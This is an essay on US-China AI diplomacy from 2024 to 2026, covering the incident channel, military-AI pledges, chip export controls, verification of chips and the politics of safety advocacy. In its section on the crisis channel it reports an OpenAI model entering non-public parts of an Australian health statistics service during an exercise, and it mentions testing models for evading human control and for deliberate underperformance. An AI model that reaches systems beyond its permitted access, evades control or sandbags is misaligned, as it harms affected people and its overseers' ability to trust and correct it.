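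Before Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York, and American officials proposed a channel for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry said the two sides had held a first dialogue on AI as part of their economic and trade consultations. The Geneva talks, held two years earlier, were not part of those consultations. The leaders then agreed to create the incident channel and to continue the dialogue in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

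The American and Chinese texts match closely, apart from the name of the technology. The White House used the term "super intelligence", or SI, and said the leaders had agreed to use it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, and the Chinese one uses "AI". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, whereas researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. A reader who assumes the researchers' meaning might conclude that a channel for "SI incidents" covers none of the models now in use.

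Trump and Xi met again at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails". The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no guardrails and no agreement on AI. It reports that Xi called on the two countries to coordinate on AI safety and keep AI under human control. Trump warned at the same talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

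The next day, Bessent described a more specific result, telling CNBC that both leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", as AsiaOne reported. Later in the interview he limited this to major military operations, which is much narrower, because the broader version would cover every armed drone. Xinhua's account mentions no military agreement, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

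It is unclear whether the November round of the AI dialogue took place separately from the summit. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date, and a week later Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the round as due that month. Neither government appears to have published an account of it since. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

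### What the commitments require

| Agreement | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Nothing | Everything, including whether to meet again |
| Lima, November 2024 | People, not AI, decide whether to use nuclear weapons | AI in early warning or in advice to commanders |
| Beijing, May 2026 | The governments hold talks on AI | The date, agenda and participants |
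| Washington, September 2026 | They meet again by the end of November and create an incident channel | Which incidents to report, and how fast |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 (Bessent's account) | A person takes part in major military decisions | What "major" and "involved" mean, and whether China agrees |

None of these commitments is legally binding. Lonergan notes that the 2026 measures have no enforcement or verification and don't restrain either country's AI development. She compares them to the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, voluntary steps that make rivals' behaviour easier to interpret and accidental escalation less likely. By that standard, a hotline can be worthwhile even though it doesn't limit weapons.

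The nuclear promise is the most precise, but it probably changed little, since there is no sign that either country planned to let a machine decide to launch. It doesn't cover the harder problem of a president who personally decides to launch, within minutes, because of an AI system's mistaken warning.

Xi's calls for human control add even less, because China had already said in its Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 that AI should always remain under human control. A specialist who recognises the phrase can tell American officials that it is an old position rather than a concession.

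### Using the channel in a crisis

A warning channel is most useful when one side might mistake an accident for an attack. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the model had entered a Chinese telecoms network instead, Chinese officials might well have taken the intrusion for U.S. spying.

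A made-up example shows how much a warning could help. Suppose Chinese officials find an American model in a network and think there is a 30% chance that it got there by accident and a 70% chance that somebody sent it. They expect Washington to send an alert after 90% of accidents, and also after 20% of deliberate attacks, to disguise them as accidents. An alert would then raise their estimate of the chance of an accident from 30% to 66%, while no alert would lower it to 5%.

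So once a channel exists, an intrusion that Washington doesn't report looks more likely to be deliberate. That would be a problem if Washington often failed to report accidents, perhaps because a company hadn't noticed them, was slow to tell the government, or thought them too minor to mention. If Washington reported only 40% of accidents, the chance that an unreported intrusion was an accident would be 24%. Chinese officials who still assumed that Washington reported 90% would put that chance at 5% and might retaliate.

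As of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what they would have to report, or what either side should do after an alert. Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the countries still lack shared criteria for when to give notice and a common understanding of how to respond. A channel with vague rules could be worse than none if each side expects more than the other delivers.

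China specialists can help by finding out which Chinese office would receive an alert at night and how quickly that office could reach someone with authority. They can also help write a standard message in advance, because a hurried translation might pair words that don't mean the same thing.

Even a well-designed channel may go unanswered. Beijing suspended several military channels after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022. China's defence minister also declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. In both cases, China refused contact when a crisis made it most useful, probably to show displeasure. An AI channel might do better if technical staff used it often for minor incidents, because calls would then carry less political meaning. The title of Kelly and colleagues' paper recommends "a habit of talking" before the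 first AI crisis.

### Safety in parallel

Sheehan thinks binding agreements are probably out of reach for now, so he proposes a more modest approach he calls "AI safety in parallel". Each country makes its own AI safer because its own security depends on it, whatever the other does. The most important decisions are therefore domestic. Talks help each side get better at safety and see what the other is doing.

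Sheehan expects the first benefit to come mainly from sharing ways to test models for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading human control. Research on the safety of advanced models is more established in the United States, but China has more experience of regulating AI. Its regulators require companies to register and test models, and have made rules on labelling AI-generated content and on companion chatbots. Sheehan thinks the United States could learn from how this system works, but doesn't want it to copy the parts that restrict speech.

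The second benefit doesn't depend on trust. Americans can't simply believe Chinese officials who say they take a risk "very seriously", but if they ask how the officials test for it and what they do when a model fails, they will often learn whether the officials have given it serious thought. Sheehan calls this confidence in the other side's understanding, as opposed to its intentions. He expects that without such contact, leaders in each country will assume the other is ignoring safety.

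He also sets the condition that the talks must not become a place where China offers to do more on safety in return for more chips. He argues that grudging safety work wouldn't succeed, and that the Americans should walk away if Chinese officials want only to bargain. The September arrangement makes this condition harder to meet, because the AI dialogue began inside the trade consultations and Bessent, who speaks publicly for the dialogue, is also closely involved in the trade talks.

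Moonshot, a Chinese company, has already taken the kind of step that Sheehan's approach relies on. It removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, although no treaty required it to. Moonshot accepted a resulting drop in the model's score on a hacking test, from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

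But the predecessor scored 33%, so the filtering removed only about a sixth of the new version's gain in hacking ability. And because anyone can download the model, others may be able to train the missing skills back in. The case shows that a Chinese developer will give up some capability for safety without an agreement, but it doesn't show that such unilateral steps are enough. Talks could help if American and Chinese testers compared how well such filtering works and how easily others can undo it.

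Sheehan acknowledges that his approach may prove insufficient. Its main weakness is that each country does only what it judges to be in its own interest. That works well for precautions that require little sacrifice and for risks that fall mostly on the country taking the precautions. But a country that delayed releasing a model for a long time could fall behind while the other side enjoyed much of the benefit, so such a delay would probably require an agreement that each side could verify.

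### What rivals can safely share

Sharing safety research can give a rival useful knowledge about building AI. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, considers whether joint work on a topic would advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give the other side an opportunity to do harm. It concludes that verification methods and shared protocols may be suitable topics by those standards.

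Verification is a natural choice for joint work because both countries would have to trust the equipment that checks an agreement, and each is more likely to trust equipment it helped design. Most of the work also concerns chips, sensors and cryptography, so it teaches neither side much about training a better model. Verification can still expose secrets, because an inspector who can tell how a data centre uses its chips may learn something about its owner's methods.

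Protocols are agreed procedures, such as how to report an incident or when to stop an experiment. A shared form for incident reports would reveal almost nothing about how a model works, and it would fill one of the gaps in the September agreement.

Tests for dangerous capabilities are harder to share. A good test of whether a model can help make a pathogen may contain questions and answers that would help a person make one. Testers could keep those secret and still explain how they choose experts, score answers and check whether a model is deliberately underperforming. Sheehan similarly suggests discussing broader approaches to testing if technical exchanges are too risky. Kyle Chan has said cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal no sensitive details.

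Sheehan offers a rough rule for doubtful cases. If a technique would make a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. If the capability gain is equivalent to 2% more training compute, it amounts to only about five days of progress, so the tradeoff looks good even if only China makes that gain. But nobody can measure safety that precisely, and a developer might exaggerate the safety benefit.

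Making a technology safer can also encourage people to take more risks with it, as modest safety improvements sometimes did in Stafford and colleagues' model. This is a reason to share large improvements first and to say plainly which risks a technique does not address.

### Objections to the talks

One objection to dialogue is that China may use talks to delay American restrictions. That would be a serious drawback if Washington held back new chip rules to keep the talks going. It didn't in November 2026, when the Commerce Department tightened the rules days before the Shenzhen summit and the leaders met anyway. One case doesn't rule out this risk, but it shows that talks can continue alongside new restrictions. The risk is probably greater when a president badly wants a trade deal, since officials may then put off anything that could upset Beijing.

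Another objection is that Chinese participants will gather intelligence. They surely will, and questions about a particular test can reveal which dangers worry American labs and which they can't yet detect. The former officials in Chow's article reply that Washington also learns about China's advances and vulnerabilities. This is a reasonable answer as long as the American delegation includes people who know China well enough to interpret what they hear, since engineers without that knowledge might explain a great deal and learn little.

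China's fears make it less likely that the talks are purely a trick. According to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Beijing worries that American companies will build powerful hacking systems, deny China access to them and leave Chinese telecoms and infrastructure exposed. This worry gives Beijing a real reason to want rules on misuse and a way to communicate in a crisis, but also a reason to speed up its own work on AI agents. Sincere interest in the talks therefore doesn't mean China will slow down.

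Critics complain that talks produce only words, and so far they are mostly right. In two and a half years, official diplomacy has produced one narrow promise about nuclear weapons and a channel whose rules nobody has published. Jeffrey Prescott wrote for Carnegie that the summit for which Trump "threw Xi a party" may come to look like a fatal blunder, because both governments and the AI industry chose ceremony over action. Supporters can reply that the meetings cost little and that crisis channels take time to build. But this defense depends on what talks may do later, and it will weaken if the channel still has no published rules in a year.

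Good evidence also supports the objection that leaders matter more than experts. Track-two talks had been running since 2019, yet the official talks stopped after Geneva and resumed only once Trump and Xi began meeting regularly in 2026. If experts had determined what happened, you would expect steadier progress. Trump also said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and no expert dialogue seems to have changed his mind.

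Experts probably have more influence over what an agreement contains than over when it happens. A president can quickly decide to create an incident channel, but someone else has to define what counts as an incident, and that goes faster if specialists from both countries have already debated the definition. If the channel's rules end up including the risk grades and reporting deadlines that track-two participants have been discussing, that would be the best evidence so far that the meetings matter.

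## Whether restricting China helps or hinders agreement with it

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department restricted China's use of American AI chips in other countries' data centres. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent also speaks for the AI dialogue with China, so the Treasury is both restricting China and negotiating with it.

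The record since 2022 shows that chip controls and talks on AI safety can coexist, but there is no sign that the controls have led Beijing to make a safety commitment. The US and Chinese governments also haven't publicly tried to negotiate the kind of agreement that would strain their relations most, such as a limit on training the most powerful models.

### Chips as something to trade

Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* reports that during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Bessent said the two countries would set up an AI safety protocol, and that this was possible only because the United States was ahead. Anthropic called for stricter export controls the same week. If Bessent is right, competitive work makes cooperative work possible, because Beijing negotiates only with a country that has something it wants.

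In theory, Washington has a lot to offer China. If China went back to buying 20% of Nvidia's output, roughly its share before the controls, it would get about five times as much computing power as Huawei makes in 2026. McGuire's projections imply a rise to about ten times in 2027.

So far, Washington has traded chip policy for other things. In 2025 it relaxed controls in exchange for a share of Nvidia's revenue and for rare earths. Beijing may also not want the chips on offer. AsiaOne reported that in November 2026 Bessent described "a paucity of orders" for the H200 and attributed it to China building up its own chip industry.

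A chips-for-safety deal would also be hard to enforce, because Washington can't take back a chip it has delivered. Suppose Beijing loses 3 units of value a year by keeping a safety rule and gains 5 a year from American compute. If Washington delivers five years' worth of chips at the start, Beijing gains 25 whether or not it keeps the rule, so it does best to break it. If Washington instead rents out the compute one year at a time and stops when Beijing breaks the rule, Beijing saves 3 a year by breaking it but loses 5.

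Rented compute is therefore better to trade than chips, and the November rule gave Washington more control over it. But Beijing will value rented compute less if Washington can cut it off at any time. Sheehan's objection to trading chips for safety work also applies to rented compute.

### Two plans for bargaining from strength

Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed an "entente", an idea he credited to a RAND draft. A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, scale up AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and would offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported its strategy of promoting democracy. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated. Eventually they would do better to accept the same terms and "give up competing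 with democracies in order to receive all the benefits".

Under this plan, the important agreement comes after one side has nearly won. Beijing would have to watch the coalition pull ahead for years without doing anything drastic. The terms also go far beyond AI safety. A government that expects the bargain to end its rule has little reason to accept it, even if the economic benefits are large. In the race models, this counts as high enmity, which makes the side that is behind more willing to take risks.

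*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, starts from the opposite expectation. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then running Scale AI, which sells data and software to AI labs and the Pentagon. They argue that a state that saw a rival about to gain control of superintelligence would sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, if necessary, by bombing data centres. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after mutual assured destruction. They reason that no country can safely bid for dominance because its rivals could sabotage the attempt, which gives the great powers a reason to agree on where the limits are.

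Hendrycks and colleagues still want the United States to be strong. They favour more domestic chipmaking and close tracking of AI chips to keep them away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Unlike the entente, their plan leaves China able to stop an American project, and this ability helps hold the agreement together. If they are right about sabotage, the entente would fail before it reached the bargaining stage.

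Their plan has its own weakness, since each side must be able to tell when the other is close to AGI. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, raised this problem in *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in The Cairo Review that also makes the fullest case against the controls. Nobody will know exactly when a lab is about to reach AGI, so either government might attack a data centre on a mistaken guess. To avoid this, the two governments would need good information about each other's projects, which they are more likely to get through inspections and dialogue than through spying alone.

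### Whether a weaker rival wants limits

A country that expects to lose a race may prefer to call it off. The public positions of Xi and Trump fit this idea. In Shenzhen, Xi urged the United States and China to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump opposed global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

But a country can call for coordination without giving up anything, as it would have to if it accepted a limit. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the laggard is much less willing than the leader to join a pause, because racing is its best chance of winning. Beijing might also want only the limits that would hold back American labs.

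The Cold War suggests that a weaker rival will accept some agreements and refuse others. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up once an international authority had taken control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and kept building its own. The two countries set up a hotline in 1963, when the United States was far ahead in missiles. They first agreed to limit long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. Western governments restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc throughout.

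If AI follows the same pattern, a large American lead will do little to prevent an incident channel but may delay an agreement that limits development, because Beijing won't want to make its second place permanent. The pattern is based on a small number of cases, and missiles are much easier to count than AI capabilities. Still, the agreements of 2026 fit this pattern, since they are all similar to hotlines.

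### Tools that could also verify a treaty

Any agreement to limit training would probably depend on counting chips, which is easier when few companies can make them. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips and SMIC makes most of Huawei's new ones, so inspectors would have few factories to watch. Export controls help keep the number of factories small by preventing China from buying the tools for more advanced ones.

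The controls also make some chips harder to count. Nvidia's licensed sales to China leave a record, which smugglers try to avoid. Epoch AI's figures for known and smuggled chips put China's total between 1.4 and 2.7 million H100-equivalents, and the uncertainty comes from a black market that exists because of the controls.

The November rule may also reduce uncertainty about how much American compute Chinese companies rent, since current estimates vary more than tenfold. It requires overseas data centres that serve companies in China, Russia, Iran or Cuba to identify their end users, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). It also adds licensing requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Good data-centre records of who rents what would narrow the range of estimates, and inspectors could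 later use the same kind of record to check compliance with a treaty.

Senators have also proposed that the Commerce Department track AI chips. One way to do this is to time how quickly a chip replies to a trusted server. The server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away, because light travels 3,000 kilometres in that time and the signal has to go there and back. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore that quickly is not in Shenzhen. Delaying the reply only makes a chip look further away, so a smuggler who wanted it to look closer would have to steal its key or move the chip.

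This check is well suited to enforcing export controls, where the main thing to establish is that a chip is outside China. A treaty would require more:

- Inspectors would need to know which building a chip is in, so they would need many more servers, placed much closer to the chips.
- They would need to know what the chip is doing. A location check can't distinguish training a new model from answering users' questions.
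- They would need to cover Huawei's chips, which American law can't force Huawei to modify.
- China would want to check American chips too. About 94% of the advanced chips in Epoch AI's worldwide count are outside China, so most of the counting would happen in the United States and other countries.

The hardest problem may be trust in the device. In mid-2025 the Chinese government summoned Nvidia over claims that its chips could be tracked or shut down remotely. Nvidia denied the claims, and the University of Technology Sydney (UTS 2025) judged that their truth mattered less than the signal that Beijing was moving away from foreign chips. If Washington requires trackers to catch smugglers, Beijing will probably treat them as spying equipment, even if the same circuit would be useful in a treaty. The engineering could carry over to a treaty version, but the two countries would probably have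 to build and test it together.

### Trust, and the case for safety inside China

Beijing objected to the November rule at once. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson called it "typical economic coercion" and said it ran counter to the two countries' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry said the rule departed from the leaders' consensus, and it threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). A month earlier, the ministry had protested when Washington ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

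Beijing did not threaten to leave the AI dialogue in either of its statements about the November rule, and the Commerce Ministry asked to settle the dispute through consultation. A China specialist can compare the wording with earlier protests to judge how angry Beijing really is. The leaders' meeting two days later was friendly. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, described hand-holding and a brief hug but reported that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

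Restrictions might do more harm lower down, among the people in China who argue for safety rules. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan. The plan opens by saying that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. Transformer reported that a Chinese participant at one gathering said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for guardrails.

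The mechanism is plausible. A Chinese scientist who proposes a safety test that delays new models has to explain why China should slow down when Washington has announced that it is trying to dominate. American advocates of safety rules face the same objection in reverse. When Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on Capitol Hill in 2026 with two Chinese scientists, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials.

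The evidence is thin, though, because Sacks reported one participant's remark, and it was about the language of the AI plan, not the chip controls. A government could keep the controls and stop talking about dominance. Chinese safety work has also continued since then, including Moonshot's decision to remove cyberattack material from its training data.

Blacklists interfere with dialogue more directly. Triolo noted that the US government had blacklisted several leading Chinese AI organisations, which made it harder for them to attend international AI conferences. He also pointed out that Chinese researchers attended a 2025 meeting in Singapore on research priorities for AI safety, but no leading Chinese AI company did. The companies may have had other reasons for staying away. Still, officials could reduce this obstacle without selling China any chips, for instance by making it clear that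 listed organisations can take part in safety meetings.

### Retaliation, costs and self-sufficiency

The Cairo Review essay describes three harms from the controls. The first is economic. Triolo estimates that disruption to companies such as Nvidia, ASML and Samsung has cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and he expects lower research budgets to hurt them for a decade. China has also retaliated by restricting critical minerals and rare earths, which threatens production at electric car makers and other manufacturers. The second harm is the loss of the good AI could do in medicine, climate science and green technology in China. The third is the loss of any chance at an international safety regime.

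Triolo doesn't show how he reached his figure of hundreds of billions. Nvidia at first expected the 2025 restriction on the H20 to cost it up to $5.5 billion. It then reported a charge of $4.5 billion and estimated that it would lose about $8 billion in H20 sales the following quarter, though strong demand elsewhere has softened such losses. Triolo has a stronger case that American officials seldom count the benefits AI could bring to people in China. He also argues that China's leading AI developers are civilian companies with few or no military links. That may be true, but CSET found that China's armed forces relied on American technology for their AI chips.

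Retaliation matters for AI agreements mainly because it uses up leverage. In July 2025 the United States lifted its controls on chip-design software to get China to resume rare earth exports. It gave up one restriction to undo China's response to others, and gained nothing for safety. The more each side can hurt the other, the more of their bargaining will go toward restoring what they had before.

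The United States also loses leverage once China no longer needs American chips. Triolo writes that even Eric Schmidt, who chaired the commission that recommended tighter controls on chipmaking tools, now basically admits that the controls sped up Chinese AI. Phenomenal World (2025) judged that the restrictions were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how Chinese developers adapted by using chips that met the rules, designing models that need less compute, and improving their software.

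Most of this adaptation is in models and software, where China has done well. Washington's leverage comes from chips, where Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind". But that leverage could end long before China catches up. Beijing blocked imports of the H20 while Huawei was far behind Nvidia, and it could decide to do without American chips entirely if it cared more about independence than about falling behind. So if Washington ever means to trade chips for a safety agreement, it should probably do so in the next few years.

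### Taiwan

TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. Triolo argues that if Beijing believed American companies were using those chips to approach AGI, it might take action against Taiwan that it would not otherwise consider.

The controls have weakened one of Beijing's reasons to avoid a war that would stop TSMC's factories. Before them, such a war would have cut off advanced AI chips to both countries. Now China gets relatively few of its new chips from TSMC, while the United States gets nearly all of its best ones there. A war would therefore reduce China's supply of new AI chips less than before and could narrow the American lead.

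However, attacking Taiwan would be a slow way to stop an American lab. The chips already in data centres would keep working, and a lab that was six months from AGI would probably have most of the chips it needed. Beijing could act faster through cyberattacks or sabotage. An attack would make more sense if Beijing expected the race to last many years, but TSMC has started making advanced chips in Arizona, so its factories in Taiwan will gradually matter less. Beijing's decision about Taiwan will also depend much more on politics, the military balance and the losses a war would bring than on AI.

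Even a small increase in the chance of such a war would be a serious drawback, since the war could kill huge numbers of people and draw in two nuclear powers. The danger is greater if each side misjudges how close the other is to winning. *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* argues that neither governments nor companies have a clear idea of what winning would mean, which makes such mistakes easy to make.

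### Talks and controls from 2022 to 2026

Triolo wrote in 2025 that American policy "has blocked—and will continue to preclude" progress on an international regime for AI safety. Events since the first controls allow a partial test of this claim.

| Period | Restrictions on China | AI diplomacy |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to September 2023 | First chip controls | No official talks between the two governments on AI |
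| October to November 2023 | Controls tightened | China signs the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks at a summit in Britain, two weeks later |
| 2024 | Controls stay, then tighten in December | Talks in Geneva and a joint statement on nuclear weapons |
| 2025 | New bans, several reversals, then H200 sales allowed | No official talks |
| January to September 2026 | H200 sales still allowed, but few orders | Agreement on a dialogue and an incident channel |
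| October to November 2026 | Limits on Chinese AI in federal agencies and on rented chips | Leaders meet, and Bessent reports a pledge on military AI |

Controls and talks are clearly compatible. China signed the Bletchley Declaration just after one tightening of the controls, and Xi met Trump just after another. Triolo's first recommendation was a bilateral mechanism for discussing AI, and the two governments agreed on one in September 2026 without ending the controls. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the mechanism was due to meet by November.

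A weaker form of Triolo's claim still holds, because he was writing about guardrails that the whole world could accept, and those still don't exist. He had also suggested easing controls on some chips to build confidence, and Washington did ease them before the 2026 talks. On 9 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to China (Babic and Wong, 2026, *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*). Someone who agrees with Triolo could argue that this concession made the talks possible.

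The record gives no better support to the view that pressure brought China into talks. The controls had been in place for nineteen months before the Geneva talks, which led to no second round. Talks also didn't become more frequent when the controls tightened or less frequent when they loosened. In 2026, Trump and Xi began meeting regularly and were trying to preserve a trade truce. The September announcement also followed weeks of calls for stricter AI regulation from prominent people in technology and politics, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. Any of these could explain that year's talks, even if the chip controls had little to do with them.

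Triolo's account also underrates American opposition to global rules. Trump rejected such rules in November 2026, partly because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Even if Beijing had forgiven every export control, it would have had no American offer of binding limits to accept.

### China as an argument against regulation

Some of the American resistance to limits comes from companies that cite competition with China when they oppose rules at home. *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell, traces how technology companies and investors have used the idea of a race with China since 2017 in advertisements, industry papers, congressional testimony and submissions to the government. It also compares that idea with what Chinese leaders have said and done.

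Liu described the main cases in Transformer. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, the first American bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website which warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its suggestions to the Trump administration for the AI Action Plan. It invoked China in every proposal, including those for faster construction of data centres, more use of AI in government and looser copyright limits on training data.

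The argument that restraining American technology companies would help China is older than today's AI models. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg went to a congressional hearing with notes warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York. In 2021 an industry group that included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook argued that four antitrust bills would threaten national security. Twelve former security officials then signed a similar letter, and Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations that big technology companies funded or were linked to. Meanwhile, the Chinese government was tightening antitrust enforcement against its own technology companies, including Alibaba and Tencent.

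Politicians use the argument too. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses linked light regulation to American values and that several senators then made the same link. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a Republican and a Democratic senator at a 2025 hearing who both wanted to beat China, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

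These cases show that companies with a commercial interest in the argument often use it, but not that it is false or how much difference it makes. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected mainly that the bill singled out the largest models regardless of how risky their uses were. By May 2026, according to Axios, both OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315, an Illinois bill that would require safety reports from AI labs.

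Whether the claim is true depends on the race's supposed goal. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". China's main plan for spreading AI through its economy doesn't mention AGI, its latest five-year plan mentions only exploring paths towards it, and the government has made no concerted effort to pool its compute in one project. Chan similarly told Congress that China is running several AI races, in areas such as efficiency. A critic quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) says the real race to AGI is mostly among American companies.

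On the other hand, China has said since 2017 that it wants to be a world leader in AI by 2030, and in 2018 Xi told officials to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies". Several Chinese companies say they are pursuing AGI. So China is competing hard in AI, even if its government isn't making an all-out attempt to reach AGI first. It could start one if it came to believe that the US government was making one, and American talk of a race makes that more likely.

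Transformer, which Hashim edits, discloses a funding connection to Liu's account. Its primary funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also funds the centre where Liu is a resident journalist. But the foundation funded CSET too, and Liu's article names both among the groups that shaped Biden's chip policy, so the connection gives no obvious reason to expect a bias against the controls.

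People who talk about competition with China want different policies. Anthropic wants stricter chip controls and has supported some safety rules for American labs, including its own. Meta has funded a group that ran advertisements about the race with China and opposes a patchwork of state AI laws. Meta also belongs to an industry council that has resisted tighter export controls. Nvidia calls the controls misguided and argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Each position suits the company's business. For example, Anthropic competes with Chinese labs, while Nvidia wants to sell them chips.

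A treaty that limited how companies train the most powerful models would have to bind American labs as well as Chinese ones, and Washington would need domestic rules to enforce its side. Someone who supports both chip controls and safety rules could accept such a treaty if inspectors could verify compliance. A company that cites China to avoid testing its own models would probably oppose it, even if Beijing agreed to every inspection.

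## Whether safety-motivated analysts became more hawkish

Several of the people who first argued for chip controls had come to AI policy because they feared an AI catastrophe. Critics say that this community has since helped to turn Washington against China. The charge combines three claims, and each needs different evidence:

- Individual analysts changed their minds. Showing this takes statements by the same person from before and after the change.
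- Money and jobs drew newcomers into competitive work. This could happen without anybody changing their mind, and the evidence would be in grants, job advertisements and career histories.
- Analysts kept their views while officials or companies put their work to harsher use. Here the test is whether governments went further than the analysts had recommended.

The public record contains few clear cases of analysts changing their minds. There is better evidence that policy went further than the early papers, though some of the officials responsible had helped write them. Foreign-policy professionals report pressure to sound tough on China, but nobody seems to have measured it among people who work on AI safety.

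### The accusation

*Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023), published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, made an early version of the charge. It argued that longtermists had quietly pressed the White House for years to be more aggressive towards China. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, and it is one reason many effective altruists work on AI risk. The article called longtermists key players in the October 2022 controls and based this on public documents. Matheny, for example, had urged the House Budget Committee in September 2020 to support multilateral controls on chipmaking tools. A 2024 follow-up, *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China*, claimed that the controls showed every sign of careful direction by CSET.

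Neither article is really about people changing their minds. In Jacobin's account, longtermists had favoured a hard line for years because they feared advanced AI in the hands of authoritarian governments. The documents show that several people with longtermist ties supported controls early. But the 2022 rule went further than CSET's papers had, so "careful direction" overstates CSET's role in the final policy.

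Jacobin also defined "longtermist" loosely enough to include Eric Schmidt. Some effective altruists objected that Schmidt had never expressed longtermist views and had done a lot to speed AI up. One of their colleagues replied that so many organisations with longtermist roots had joined the AI race that the movement couldn't keep disowning them. Both have a point, and any count of "hawkish longtermists" will depend heavily on the definition used.

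Triolo argues in The Cairo Review that an early concern with preventing misuse of advanced AI in general "morphed" into a focus on China in 2021 and 2022. He traces this change to compute governance, the idea of controlling how AI develops by restricting hardware. Its early advocates included Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and his co-authors on a 2018 report about malicious uses of AI. Triolo thinks they may have been right to worry about terrorists and other rogue users, but that it was a mistake to apply the idea almost exclusively to China. He also complains that nobody consulted enough people who understood the country's politics and economy.

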